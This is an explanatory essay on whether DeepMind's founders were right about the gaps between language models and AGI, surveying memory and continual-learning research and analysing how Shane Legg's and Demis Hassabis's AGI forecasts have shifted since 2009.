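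Progress has been slower in work that is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. One organisation chose the tasks and graded the work by hand, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but the models' failures closely resemble the weakness Legg described in 2023.

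The founders were therefore right that there was a gap, and it has not fully closed. The most likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a proof is either valid or not, so a model can learn from millions of attempts, whereas nobody can quickly score the choice of a research idea. DeepSeek's researchers had a similar problem with tree search because they could not train a network to judge unfinished work.

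## Is human-like memory still missing?

Legg's other main complaint about language models in 2023 was about memory. When Patel asked him what the standard tests failed to measure, one of his answers was episodic memory, the fast, lasting memory of particular events that in people depends on the hippocampus. He said that language models didn't really have it and that nobody was really testing for it.

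Legg compared the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, to working memory. The model can use anything in it immediately, but loses it when the conversation ends. He compared the weights, the network's parameters, to the synapses of the cortex. They last, but training changes them slowly, over trillions of tokens. A person who hears a name today can usually recall it tomorrow, but neither the context window nor the weights give a model that kind of memory.

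Legg said researchers were making context windows longer partly to compensate for the lack of human-like memory. He saw no "big walls" ahead, but he expected the solution to come from changing the architecture rather than from more scale, because learning a specific fact quickly and learning general patterns slowly are different optimisation problems. He thought one system might be able to do both, but that it made sense for the brain to keep them separate.

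### Why fast and slow learning conflict

Legg's argument follows complementary learning systems, a 1995 theory of the hippocampus and the cortex by McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals and then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. When they drilled it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it knew about other animals. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, but it kept its earlier knowledge.

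To see why, suppose an even smaller network has two inputs, "is a bird" and "is small", and one output, whether the animal can fly. Both weights start at zero, and the output is the sum of the weights on the inputs that apply. After each mistake, the network changes those weights equally until the output for that animal is correct. The correct output is 1 for a robin, which is a small bird, and 0 for a penguin, which is a large one.

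| Lesson | Weight on "bird" | Weight on "small" | Answer for robin | Answer for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penguin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Robin again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Penguin again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

In a small example of catastrophic forgetting, the first penguin lesson erases half of what the network had learned about robins, because both animals use the weight on "bird". Weights of 0 and 1 would give the right answer for both animals, and alternating the lessons moves the network towards them. Each round halves the remaining error on robins, so after ten rounds it is less than one in a thousand.

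Smaller corrections protect old knowledge but slow new learning. If each lesson removed only 1% of the error, the first penguin lesson would lower the answer for robins only from 1 to 0.995, but it would also lower the answer for penguins only from 0.5 to 0.495. A network that changes its shared weights so little cannot learn a fact from a single example.

According to the 1995 theory, the brain avoids this by using two memory stores. The hippocampus represents each event with its own sparse pattern of active cells, so similar events share few connections and it can store a new one without disturbing the others. Replaying events to the cortex then produces the alternation shown in the table.

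Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). They accepted evidence from rats that the cortex can also learn quickly if new information fits what the animal already knows. This weakens the case for a separate fast store in a language model, which has been trained on so much text that most new facts fit something it has already learned.

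### DeepMind's attempts to build the missing part

DeepMind had worked on memory for years before Legg gave Patel his diagnosis. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka gave a network a separate grid of numbers to write to and read from. To read, the network produces a key, compares it with every row of the grid, and averages the rows, giving the most weight to those most similar to the key. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can teach the network what to store and how to find it. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, the network could copy sequences of 50 almost perfectly, while a conventional network without the grid failed soon after 20.

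Its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, could also keep track of the order in which it had written things. Graves, Wayne and colleagues described it in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). After training on random maps of points and links, it could answer questions about routes on the London Underground. It followed directions through random maps with 98.8% accuracy, while the best conventional network they tried reached only 37% on the easiest version of the task.

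Neither system filled the gap Legg described, because each began every new problem with an empty grid. They were better working memories, and Hassabis and colleagues discussed the second system under that heading in their 2017 review. Both were hard to train and processed their input one step at a time. A transformer looks things up by comparing keys in much the same way, but it does so across its whole context and, during training, for every token at once. This lookup method became standard, without the separate grid.

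*Neural Episodic Control* (2017), by Alexander Pritzel and colleagues, including Hassabis, described an Atari-playing agent whose memory worked more like a hippocampus. For each possible action, the agent kept a table of up to half a million situations and the score that followed each one. In a new situation, it found the 50 most similar entries and averaged their scores, giving closer matches more weight. It could therefore repeat a lucky move after a single success, whereas DQN needed many small updates. After 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play, the agent's median score across 57 games was about 55% of the human level, compared with about 16% for DQN.

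The agent had lost that advantage by 40 million frames, when a version of DQN that replayed its most surprising experiences more often scored 89% to the agent's 83%. Laboratories could run a game for longer, so few needed an agent whose main strength was learning quickly at first. The table also stored expected scores for a handful of joystick moves, which have no obvious counterpart in conversation.

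DeepMind's best-known work on forgetting left the fast store out and tried to protect the slow one. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, again including Hassabis, called their method elastic weight consolidation in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). They took the idea from evidence that the brain makes the synapses behind an established skill harder to change. After a network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

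L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θᵢ is one of the network's weights, and θ*_A,ᵢ is that weight's value after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffest on the weights that mattered most for task A. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

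In the robin example, both weights get the same spring because they matter equally. With λ at 1, learning about penguins moves the weight on "bird" from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves "small" at 0.5. The network then outputs 0.75 for robins and 0.25 for penguins, a compromise that gets neither right. It misses the perfect solution because the formula penalizes changes to each weight separately, even though raising "small" would make up for lowering "bird". This is less of a problem in a large network, which has spare weights, but each new task adds springs and leaves less room to learn.

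Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, it was never good at more than about one game at a time. Adding the penalty let it stay good at several, though it still did worse than ten separate networks.

Language model developers mostly didn't need it, because they keep their old training text and can mix some of it with the new. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Adam Ibrahim and colleagues found that mixing in 5% old text was enough to match retraining from scratch when they moved a model from one English dataset to another. When the new text was German, 25% was enough. A company can therefore update its model every few months without much forgetting, but this method doesn't help a model that has to learn right away from a single conversation.

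### From episodic memory to continual learning

In 2024 Patel asked Hassabis why systems as capable as Gemini had not automated more of the economy. Hassabis answered, in part, that they lacked episodic memory, which he said meant more than long context windows. He wanted an assistant that remembered what he had told it 100 conversations earlier.

By the end of 2025, both founders were talking more about continual learning, the ability to learn new things after training without losing earlier knowledge. In Google DeepMind's December podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg gave the example of a new recruit, who is not expected to know everything on arrival but would be useless if they never learned. He suggested that a model could put new information in a retrieval system, "episodic memory, if you like", and that a further process could gradually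 train it into the underlying model, as the 1995 theory proposed for the brain.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that he wanted a technique that changes the model itself over time, which "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, and he called it "baby steps". He pointed to AlphaGo Zero as a system that had kept adding to its own knowledge, but conceded that games are much easier than the real world.

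In April he agreed with an interviewer who said developers were holding continual learning together with duct tape, according to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). He considered it crude to put everything into the context window, because that stores unimportant and mistaken things too. Even with a perfect memory of tens of millions of tokens, finding the one item that matters for the decision at hand would still take work. He estimated that a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of waking life would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

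He has wavered on whether AGI needs another major innovation. In January he leaned towards thinking it needed one or two more. In April he put the chance at 50-50, and said that otherwise incremental improvements to existing techniques might be enough. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by Legg, Hutter and others, is more definite. According to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, it says that scaling up current methods will not be enough for AGI, and lists continual learning and almost unlimited context among the things researchers are trying to add.

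The founders sounded more relaxed in public that autumn. The DeepMind Institute's September launch essay, quoted by Constantin, said the remaining gaps were expected "to be closed soon". In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that several technical limits remained.

### Longer windows, retrieval and notes

Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 in 2020 to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and ten million in tests. Gemini's developers gave it a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. From that prompt, it learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. So a model can learn something substantial from its context without any change to its weights, but it needs the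 book in its context again for every new conversation.

Models do not always make good use of text that fits in their context window. Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding a fact in a long text and asking about it in different words. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly when the texts were short, but only 69.7% when they were 32,000 tokens long.

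Newer models are much better at such tasks. One common test fills a conversation with nearly identical requests, including eight for the same kind of text, and asks the model to reproduce a specific one of those eight answers. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 26% at a million. Three months later, Anthropic reported 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so the 26% score was not a limit of the architecture.

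Learning from the context is harder for models than finding information in it. *CL-bench* (2026), by Shihan Dou and colleagues, gives models material that cannot have been in their training data, such as invented rules and unfamiliar manuals, and sets tasks that depend on it. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models in February 2026, solved 23.7% of the tasks. This score makes the model look worse than it is, because a task counts as failed if the answer misses any item on a checklist, and the checklists average about 17 items. A model that got each item right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. Still, missing 8% of the items would be worrying in work such as following a safety manual.

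With retrieval, a model doesn't have to read everything. A program stores past conversations or documents outside the model, finds the passages most similar to the current question, and puts only those in the context. DeepMind built retrieval into a language model called RETRO, which Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2022). With 7 billion parameters and a database of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

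*LongMemEval* (2024), by Di Wu and colleagues, comes close to testing what Hassabis asked for. It poses 500 questions about long histories of chats between a user and an assistant, including questions about facts that the user later changed. GPT-4o got 87% right when given only the relevant chats, but 61% when given a whole history of about 115,000 tokens. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), by Chris Latimer and colleagues, describes a system that extracts facts from each conversation, stores them, and retrieves them when needed. On the same test, a fairly small open model rose from 39% with the full history to 83.6% with the system, and a larger model reached 91.4%. For plain facts about a user, an external store now comes fairly close to providing what Legg said was missing in 2023.

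Agents also write notes for themselves. When the context window is nearly full, the agent summarises its progress in a file, clears the window and carries on from the file. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a notes tool, combined with automatic removal of outdated material from the context, raised performance on its own test of long search tasks by 39%. The method's weakness is that the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Hassabis said in April that agents were good at parts of tasks but could not yet be left to do whole tasks, partly because they lacked continual learning. He said he often saw people run dozens of agents for 40 hours, but was not sure he had seen results that justified it.

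Memory may not explain all such failures. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Every model sometimes went badly off course, for instance by misreading a delivery schedule and never recovering. But these breakdowns showed no clear connection to when the context window filled up.

### Models that change as they are used

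Google Research has published the most direct attempts to put something between the context window and the weights. *Titans* (2024), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, adds a small memory network whose own weights change while the model reads:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) · Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = ηₜ · Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ · ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ stands for the weights of the memory network after token *t*, and ℓ for its error in recalling what goes with the new token xₜ. The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term with η carries some of that surprise forward to the next few tokens, which often contain the explanation, and α makes old contents fade. Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens, and it beat GPT-4, a far larger model, on a test that scatters facts through a very long document. But Titans read one long document at a time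 in these tests, so they measure how well it retains an input, not what it would remember a week later.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues, generalises the idea. They compare today's language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Their design, Hope, has a series of memory components that update at a range of rates, from every few tokens to only rarely. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a similar transformer. That is a good result for a new architecture, but the model was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and most of the tests don't require learning anything after training. Five months after Google announced Hope, Hassabis was still calling continual learning unsolved.

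Other researchers have tried Legg's final step, training new information back into the model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, and train on them. Its score on questions about the passage, answered without access to the passage, rose from 33% to 47%. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

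Jessy Lin and colleagues measured that forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general knowledge questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%, which shows that catastrophic forgetting happens in language models as well as in the robin network. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few slots that it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts as well as it had with ordinary training, and its score on the general knowledge questions fell by only 11%. The hippocampus is thought to avoid interference in a similar way, by keeping the patterns for different events apart.

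Richard Sutton thinks the field should start again from agents that never stop learning, and he has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to pursue this. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he thinks language models supply only about a quarter of what intelligence requires. He also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a cure that draws on an algorithm called continual backprop.

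The published evidence for that algorithm, continual backprop, concerns a network's ability to keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in sequence and found that the networks gradually got worse at learning new ones. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units, but Dohare and colleagues did not show that the network remembers what it learned before.

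### Does AGI need a new architecture?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a podcast interview in February 2026 that continual learning may not be a barrier. A model starts with far more knowledge than any new employee, and a million tokens of context is equivalent to days of a person's reading. If context windows keep growing and models get better at using them, the difference between learning something and looking it up may stop mattering in most jobs.

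Patel made the opposite case in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He argued that no notes would be good enough for this to work, and that good employees likewise become valuable through months of small corrections that nobody writes down.

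Brain research supports Patel's distinction between facts and skills. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with amnesia, had most of his hippocampus surgically removed on both sides. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering his earlier practice. An agent with a good notes file has the reverse problem, because it can look up every lesson but doesn't become more skilled with practice.

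If Amodei is right, an agent with fixed weights and six months of well-kept notes on one job should improve about as much as a person does in six months, and each longer context window or better retrieval system should help further. If Patel is right, the agent should improve quickly while it collects facts and then level off, and only changing its weights should get it past that point. The results so far support Amodei's view for facts about people and projects, where retrieval works well and improved quickly. They provide little evidence about skill, because the common memory tests measure recall of earlier sessions and seldom measure whether the model has become better at anything.

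Companies might also prefer workarounds for practical reasons, even if changing the weights works better. A model that learned from each customer would need a separate set of weight changes for each one, could absorb private information or bad habits, and might no longer behave as it did when the company tested it for safety. If the model keeps notes instead, people can read, correct and delete them.

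Legg's definition of AGI does not require human-like memory. In the 2025 Google DeepMind episode, he said that a system falls short of minimal AGI, his lower threshold, if it fails at any cognitive task that people can typically do, even if testers need months to find that task. A frozen model with an excellent system for storing and retrieving information would pass if it could learn a new job as well as most people can. Nobody has published a test in which a model learns a job that well over several months.

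## Did the founders' dates stay fixed?

Legg's date has hardly moved since 2009, while Hassabis's has moved several times, both later and earlier. The dates alone make either record hard to judge. Confidence in a forecast for a fixed year should fall as the year gets closer and nothing happens, so repeating the forecast can amount to a change of mind. The two men also mean different things by AGI.

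### Legg's 2028

In October 2023 Legg told Patel that he saw "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028". He evidently meant the end of 2028, because he joked that somebody would tell him he had been wrong when 2029 came. He also said he would not be surprised if it took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* records another estimate he gave that year, an 80% chance before 2037.

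In December 2025, Shane Legg said on the Google DeepMind podcast that AGI could be one year away or five, and guessed "probably about two or so". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he still gave 50% odds by 2028, but now for what he called minimal AGI. He expected full AGI, a higher level, three to six years later.

| Date | Legg's forecast | What counts as AGI |
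|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | most likely about 2025, average 2028 | "roughly human level", with no test |
| 2011 | the same on his blog; even odds by 2028 in an interview | "human level", a term he called vague |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | doing the cognitive things people can typically do |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 for minimal AGI | the same as in 2023 |
| December 2025 | three to six years after that for full AGI | everything human minds can do, including new theories in physics and great symphonies |

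Legg's use of the word "minimal" did not lower the bar he had set for AGI in 2023. On the podcast he introduced minimal AGI as his own definition of AGI, in nearly the words he had used with Patel. He also kept the same test, in which a machine first has to pass a broad set of tasks at the level of a typical person, and then a team of people tries to find something ordinary that it cannot do. In 2025 he added that the team could have a month or two and could look inside the system, which if anything makes the test harder to pass.

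He keeps the bar there because a much higher one would exclude many people whom we normally credit with general intelligence. He added full AGI because a machine could match typical people without anyone knowing how to build one that matches Einstein or Mozart.

The comparison with 2009 is less clear, because "roughly human level" could mean either minimal or full AGI. According to Frontier Voices, a site that profiles people in AI, Legg first gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 in 2009, but his post from that year contains neither the term nor those odds. If he had something like minimal AGI in mind, his date has held. If he meant full AGI, it has slipped from about 2027 to between 2031 and 2034.

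### The arithmetic of standing still

A forecaster who learns nothing after 2009 except that AGI has not yet arrived still has to lower the probability of AGI by the end of 2028, because the dates that have already passed are ruled out. Legg's log-normal curve, with its mode of 2025 and mean of 2028, is enough to calculate by how much.

If the curve starts at the beginning of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean is 18. On a log-normal curve with spread σ, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²). Here that ratio is 1.2, so σ² is ln(1.2)/1.5, or about 0.12. The median is then 15 · e^0.12, or 16.9 years, which falls in late 2026. This agrees with David McFadzean's 2009 graph of the forecast, which according to Aigazine crosses 50% in the late 2020s.

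A forecaster can picture 1,000 possible futures spread along this curve. As time passes without AGI, the forecaster crosses out the futures in which it would already have arrived and recalculates the odds from those that remain.

| Date of asking | Crossed out | AGI between then and the end of 2028 | AGI later | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 278 | 351 | 371 | 351 of 722, or 49% |
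| December 2025 | 431 | 198 | 371 | 198 of 569, or 35% |
| December 2026 | 499 | 130 | 371 | 130 of 501, or 26% |

The 371 late futures never change, but they make up a growing share of the futures that remain. Someone who still trusted the original curve would therefore have had to keep moving the even-odds date later. It began as the start of 2027 and would have moved to early 2029 in October 2023, to the second half of 2030 in December 2025, and to mid-2031 by December 2026.

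Legg never named a starting year, so other years are worth trying. He told Patel he first formed these beliefs around 2001, and he restated them at the end of 2011. The figures from his 2011 interview imply a wider curve.

| Curve | Middle 90% | Chance by end of 2028, asked October 2023 | Asked December 2025 | Asked December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog forecast, starting 2001 | 2017–2042 | 42% | 29% | 22% |
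| Blog forecast, starting 2010 | 2019–2040 | 49% | 35% | 26% |
| Blog forecast, starting 2012 | 2020–2039 | 51% | 37% | 27% |
| 2011 interview | 2016–2060 | 30% | 19% | 14% |

The starting year makes only a modest difference. If the curve starts when Legg wrote the blog posts, he could have said 50% in October 2023 without having learned anything encouraging since 2009. By December 2025 he could not have said it without encouraging news, on any row of the table. The interview figures imply that he already needed such news in 2023, and GPT-4's release that March had given him some.

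Legg didn't need very strong evidence to return to 50% in 2025. His original curve then implied a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and raising that to 50% takes evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it arrives later. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 could plausibly supply that evidence, because Legg had told Patel in 2023 that models needed to reason step by step. Someone who repeats 50% in December 2026 needs evidence with a ratio of about 2.9, again starting from the original curve.

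An easier threshold for AGI would have had the same effect on Legg's forecast as good news, but his definitions of 2023 and 2025 rule that out for those two years. He may also have repeated a familiar round number without recalculating it. Outsiders cannot tell, because he has not published an updated curve.

However, Legg also said in 2023 that the chance of AGI before 2037 was 80%. The curve that starts in 2010 puts it at 87%, given no AGI by October 2023, so he had become a little more willing to believe in a long delay, even though he still held to 2028.

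In 2009, Legg gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. This is within about a year of a range that holds 90% of the curve and runs from early 2018 to the middle of 2037, leaving out about 2% at the early end and 8% at the late end. Because the curve is lopsided, that range is shorter than the middle 90%, which leaves out 5% at each end and runs to 2040. The close match suggests that Legg probably worked his numbers out from a single distribution, as he said.

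All this assumes that AGI arrives eventually. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a LessWrong post from 2011, asks whether the estimated chance of AI within the next ten years should at some point start to fall if AI still hasn't arrived. A commenter compared the problem to a search for something that may not exist. If there is a 10% chance that AGI never comes, the 49%, 35% and 26% for the curve starting in 2010 fall to 42%, 29% and 21%.

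The post's distinction between a fixed date and a moving window matters for interpreting Hassabis's statements. On Legg's curve, each year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI by 2028 but raises the chance of AGI within the next five years, from 47% in October 2023 to 52% in December 2025 and 54% in December 2026. The five-year chance would not begin to fall until the 2040s. Someone who believed this curve throughout and always spoke about the next few years would seem to be growing more optimistic.

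### Hassabis's moving window

Hassabis has usually answered that way, and his early answer does not fit a 20-year plan. In late 2015, when the plan he now describes had 15 years left, he told an audience that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away", according to *Will smart machines out-create us?*, published by Britain's Royal Television Society. Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Suleyman said something similar at the Disrupt London conference while he was still at DeepMind. Its headline describes general AI as "still decades away".

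Hassabis may have been trying to calm people down, since he was responding to fears Stephen Hawking had raised about AI, and a distant date makes such fears seem less pressing. Or he may have been less sure than he now remembers. Either way, anyone who relied on his public statements in 2015 would not have expected AGI around 2030.

By May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis thought AGI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In a 2024 podcast he said he would not be surprised if it came in the next decade. Early in 2025 he told Kantrowitz "probably three to five years". Later that year, he agreed in a Wired interview that the 20-year mission was "dead on track". When the interviewer took this to mean five more years, he gave "maybe 50%" for the next five to ten years. In December he again said five to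 ten years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

| Date | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | "many decades away" | well after 2035 |
| May 2023 | could be "just a few years" | late 2020s at the earliest |
| 2024 | no surprise if within the next decade | by 2034 |
| Early 2025 | "probably three to five years" | 2028–2030 |
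| Mid-2025 | five to ten years, "maybe 50%" | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2026 | "a very good chance" within five years | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The last entry comes from a profile in the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, which had named him its technology innovator of the year. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile contrasted this with an earlier estimate of three to five years. 24matins described a steady acceleration in his estimates, from five to ten years away in December 2025 to 2030 in May and 2028 or 2029 in October.

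Those three dates form a neat sequence only if it starts in December 2025. In early 2025 he had already named a window of 2028 to 2030, and the October forecast falls inside it. In the roughly 21 months between those two forecasts, he moved his estimate to the early 2030s and then back. Kanchwala also noticed that the earlier figures conflict, and mentioned longer windows given at Davos and at a summit in India in February 2026.

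The "three to five years" of mid-2026 is hard to find in Hassabis's own words. At Stanford, in the conversation published by McDowell, he said 2030 (printed as "20, 30" in the automatic transcript), plus or minus a year. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reported this as three to five years with an error of no more than a year. The two versions cover nearly the same period, so the difference matters little.

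Hassabis's April statement fits an unchanged view more easily. In the video interview *Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. Asked whether it was closer than he had thought, he said "Not really" and pointed to Legg's old blog posts. On Legg's curve, the chance of AGI within five years of April 2026 is 53%. That is a little low for "very good", but close enough that Hassabis could have held the same view since 2010, leaving aside what he had said in between.

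That is not true of October. The same curve gives a 25% chance of AGI within two years of that month and a 36% chance within three. If Hassabis thinks AGI is more likely than not by late 2029, he is now more optimistic than the old forecast, and "updating nearer and nearer" suggests he knows it.

Published accounts give several reasons for the revision. At Stanford, Hassabis said that agents and tool use had become genuinely useful in 2026, and that several things had come together earlier than he expected. This is relevant evidence, since AGI would have to carry out long tasks by itself. 澎湃新闻 suggests that progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, was another reason. That would be a poor one, because Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, and Legg told Patel in 2023 that systems like AlphaFold were not really feeding into AGI.

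24matins adds that Hassabis has admitted speaking more urgently so that governments, economists and the public will take the prospect seriously. He may believe the October forecast, but he also uses it as a warning, which makes it harder to treat as purely an estimate. The same caution applies to what he said in 2015, when he had a reason to make AGI sound far away.

### Which AGI?

Hassabis said in the April interview that "we've always been very consistent" in defining AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Because the brain is the only known example of general intelligence, he thinks a machine should have to match all of its capabilities. This is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. In 2023, Legg required only that AGI be able to do what people can typically do, so the founders have not been quite as consistent as Hassabis said.

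Hassabis has shortened his dates without lowering his standard for AGI. Early in 2025, when he said AGI was three to five years away, he told Kantrowitz that it should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, and asked whether a system could have invented Go or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. When he revised his dates in October 2026, he still wanted AGI to be able to derive general relativity, a requirement he calls the "Einstein Test". The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA reports that he also wanted consistent thinking and original ideas, and stressed the word "general".

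Hassabis's high bar for AGI means that he and Legg disagree, although both now talk about 2028. Legg gave that year for a machine that does what typical people can do, and his figures put full AGI in 2031 at the earliest. Hassabis expects something very like full AGI in 2028 or 2029. Their public forecasts for the same kind of machine therefore differ by two years or more, though Legg's figures are ten months older and he may have moved his dates earlier since.

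Suppose that in late 2028 a system passes Legg's test but fails the Einstein Test. The forecasts Legg made in 2023 and 2025 would then look accurate, while the one Hassabis made in October 2026 would be unfulfilled with a year left. Nobody could say for certain whether Legg's 2009 forecast had come true, because he had not said which of these two levels of ability he was predicting.

The 20-year plan has the same weakness. Hassabis cites Legg's old prediction when he says DeepMind is on track, but he measures AGI by his own stricter standard. If only minimal AGI arrives by 2030, people could call the plan a success by Legg's definition, though it would have failed by the one Hassabis says DeepMind has always used.

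## Which of the reasons behind the dates came true?

Legg has explained his forecast at length twice, in 2009 and in 2023, and the explanations differ. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he argued that supercomputers would keep getting faster, that the brain's design looked workable, and that researchers would find algorithms for the hardest part of it within about ten years. In 2023 he told Patel that he had formed his view around 2001, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He expected algorithms that could use so much computing and data to become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Each better algorithm would then make data and computers more valuable and attract more investment. He also thought that during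 the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

The 2009 post doesn't include data among its reasons for the date, and Legg also left it out of a talk he gave in London that Halloween. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the talk's final slide, which assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would do 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network), and scientists would understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well. Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that the promising ones would have access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.

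Legg did mention data in *The Teenies*, his January 2010 list of predictions for the coming decade. He wrote that machine learning would grow in importance because of "ever increasing quantities of data, computer power, and better algorithms". Two paragraphs later, when he explained why more groups would start AGI projects, he again listed faster computers and better learning algorithms, but included a better understanding of the brain's architecture instead of data.

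| What Legg was explaining | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Brain research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His early-2020s scenario, October 2009 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The date of AGI, December 2009 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The growth of machine learning, January 2010 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The growth of AGI projects, January 2010 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The date of AGI, October 2023 | yes | yes | yes | no |

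In 2023 Legg explained his date for AGI with the reasons he had given in 2010 for the growth of machine learning in general. He may have held all of these views since 2001 without writing them all down. Kurzweil certainly influenced him, because the 2009 post discusses Kurzweil's claim that the growth of computing power was accelerating. But Legg's known writings from those years never connect data with the date, and by 2023 anyone in the field could see how much language models depended on data. The data argument should therefore count for less as a forecast than the arguments he published in 2009.

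### Computing power

Legg measured computing power with LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's fastest computers by their LINPACK scores. Legg expected the top score to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and 10^20 before 2030 "even if things slow down a bit".

In November 2020, Japan's Fugaku held the record with a score of 4.42 × 10^17 (TOP500, 2020), a little under half of what Legg had forecast. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in May 2022. Legg's forecast was close for one made eleven years ahead. The record in late 2009 was 1.76 × 10^15, so he had predicted a rise of about 570-fold, and the actual rise was about 250-fold.

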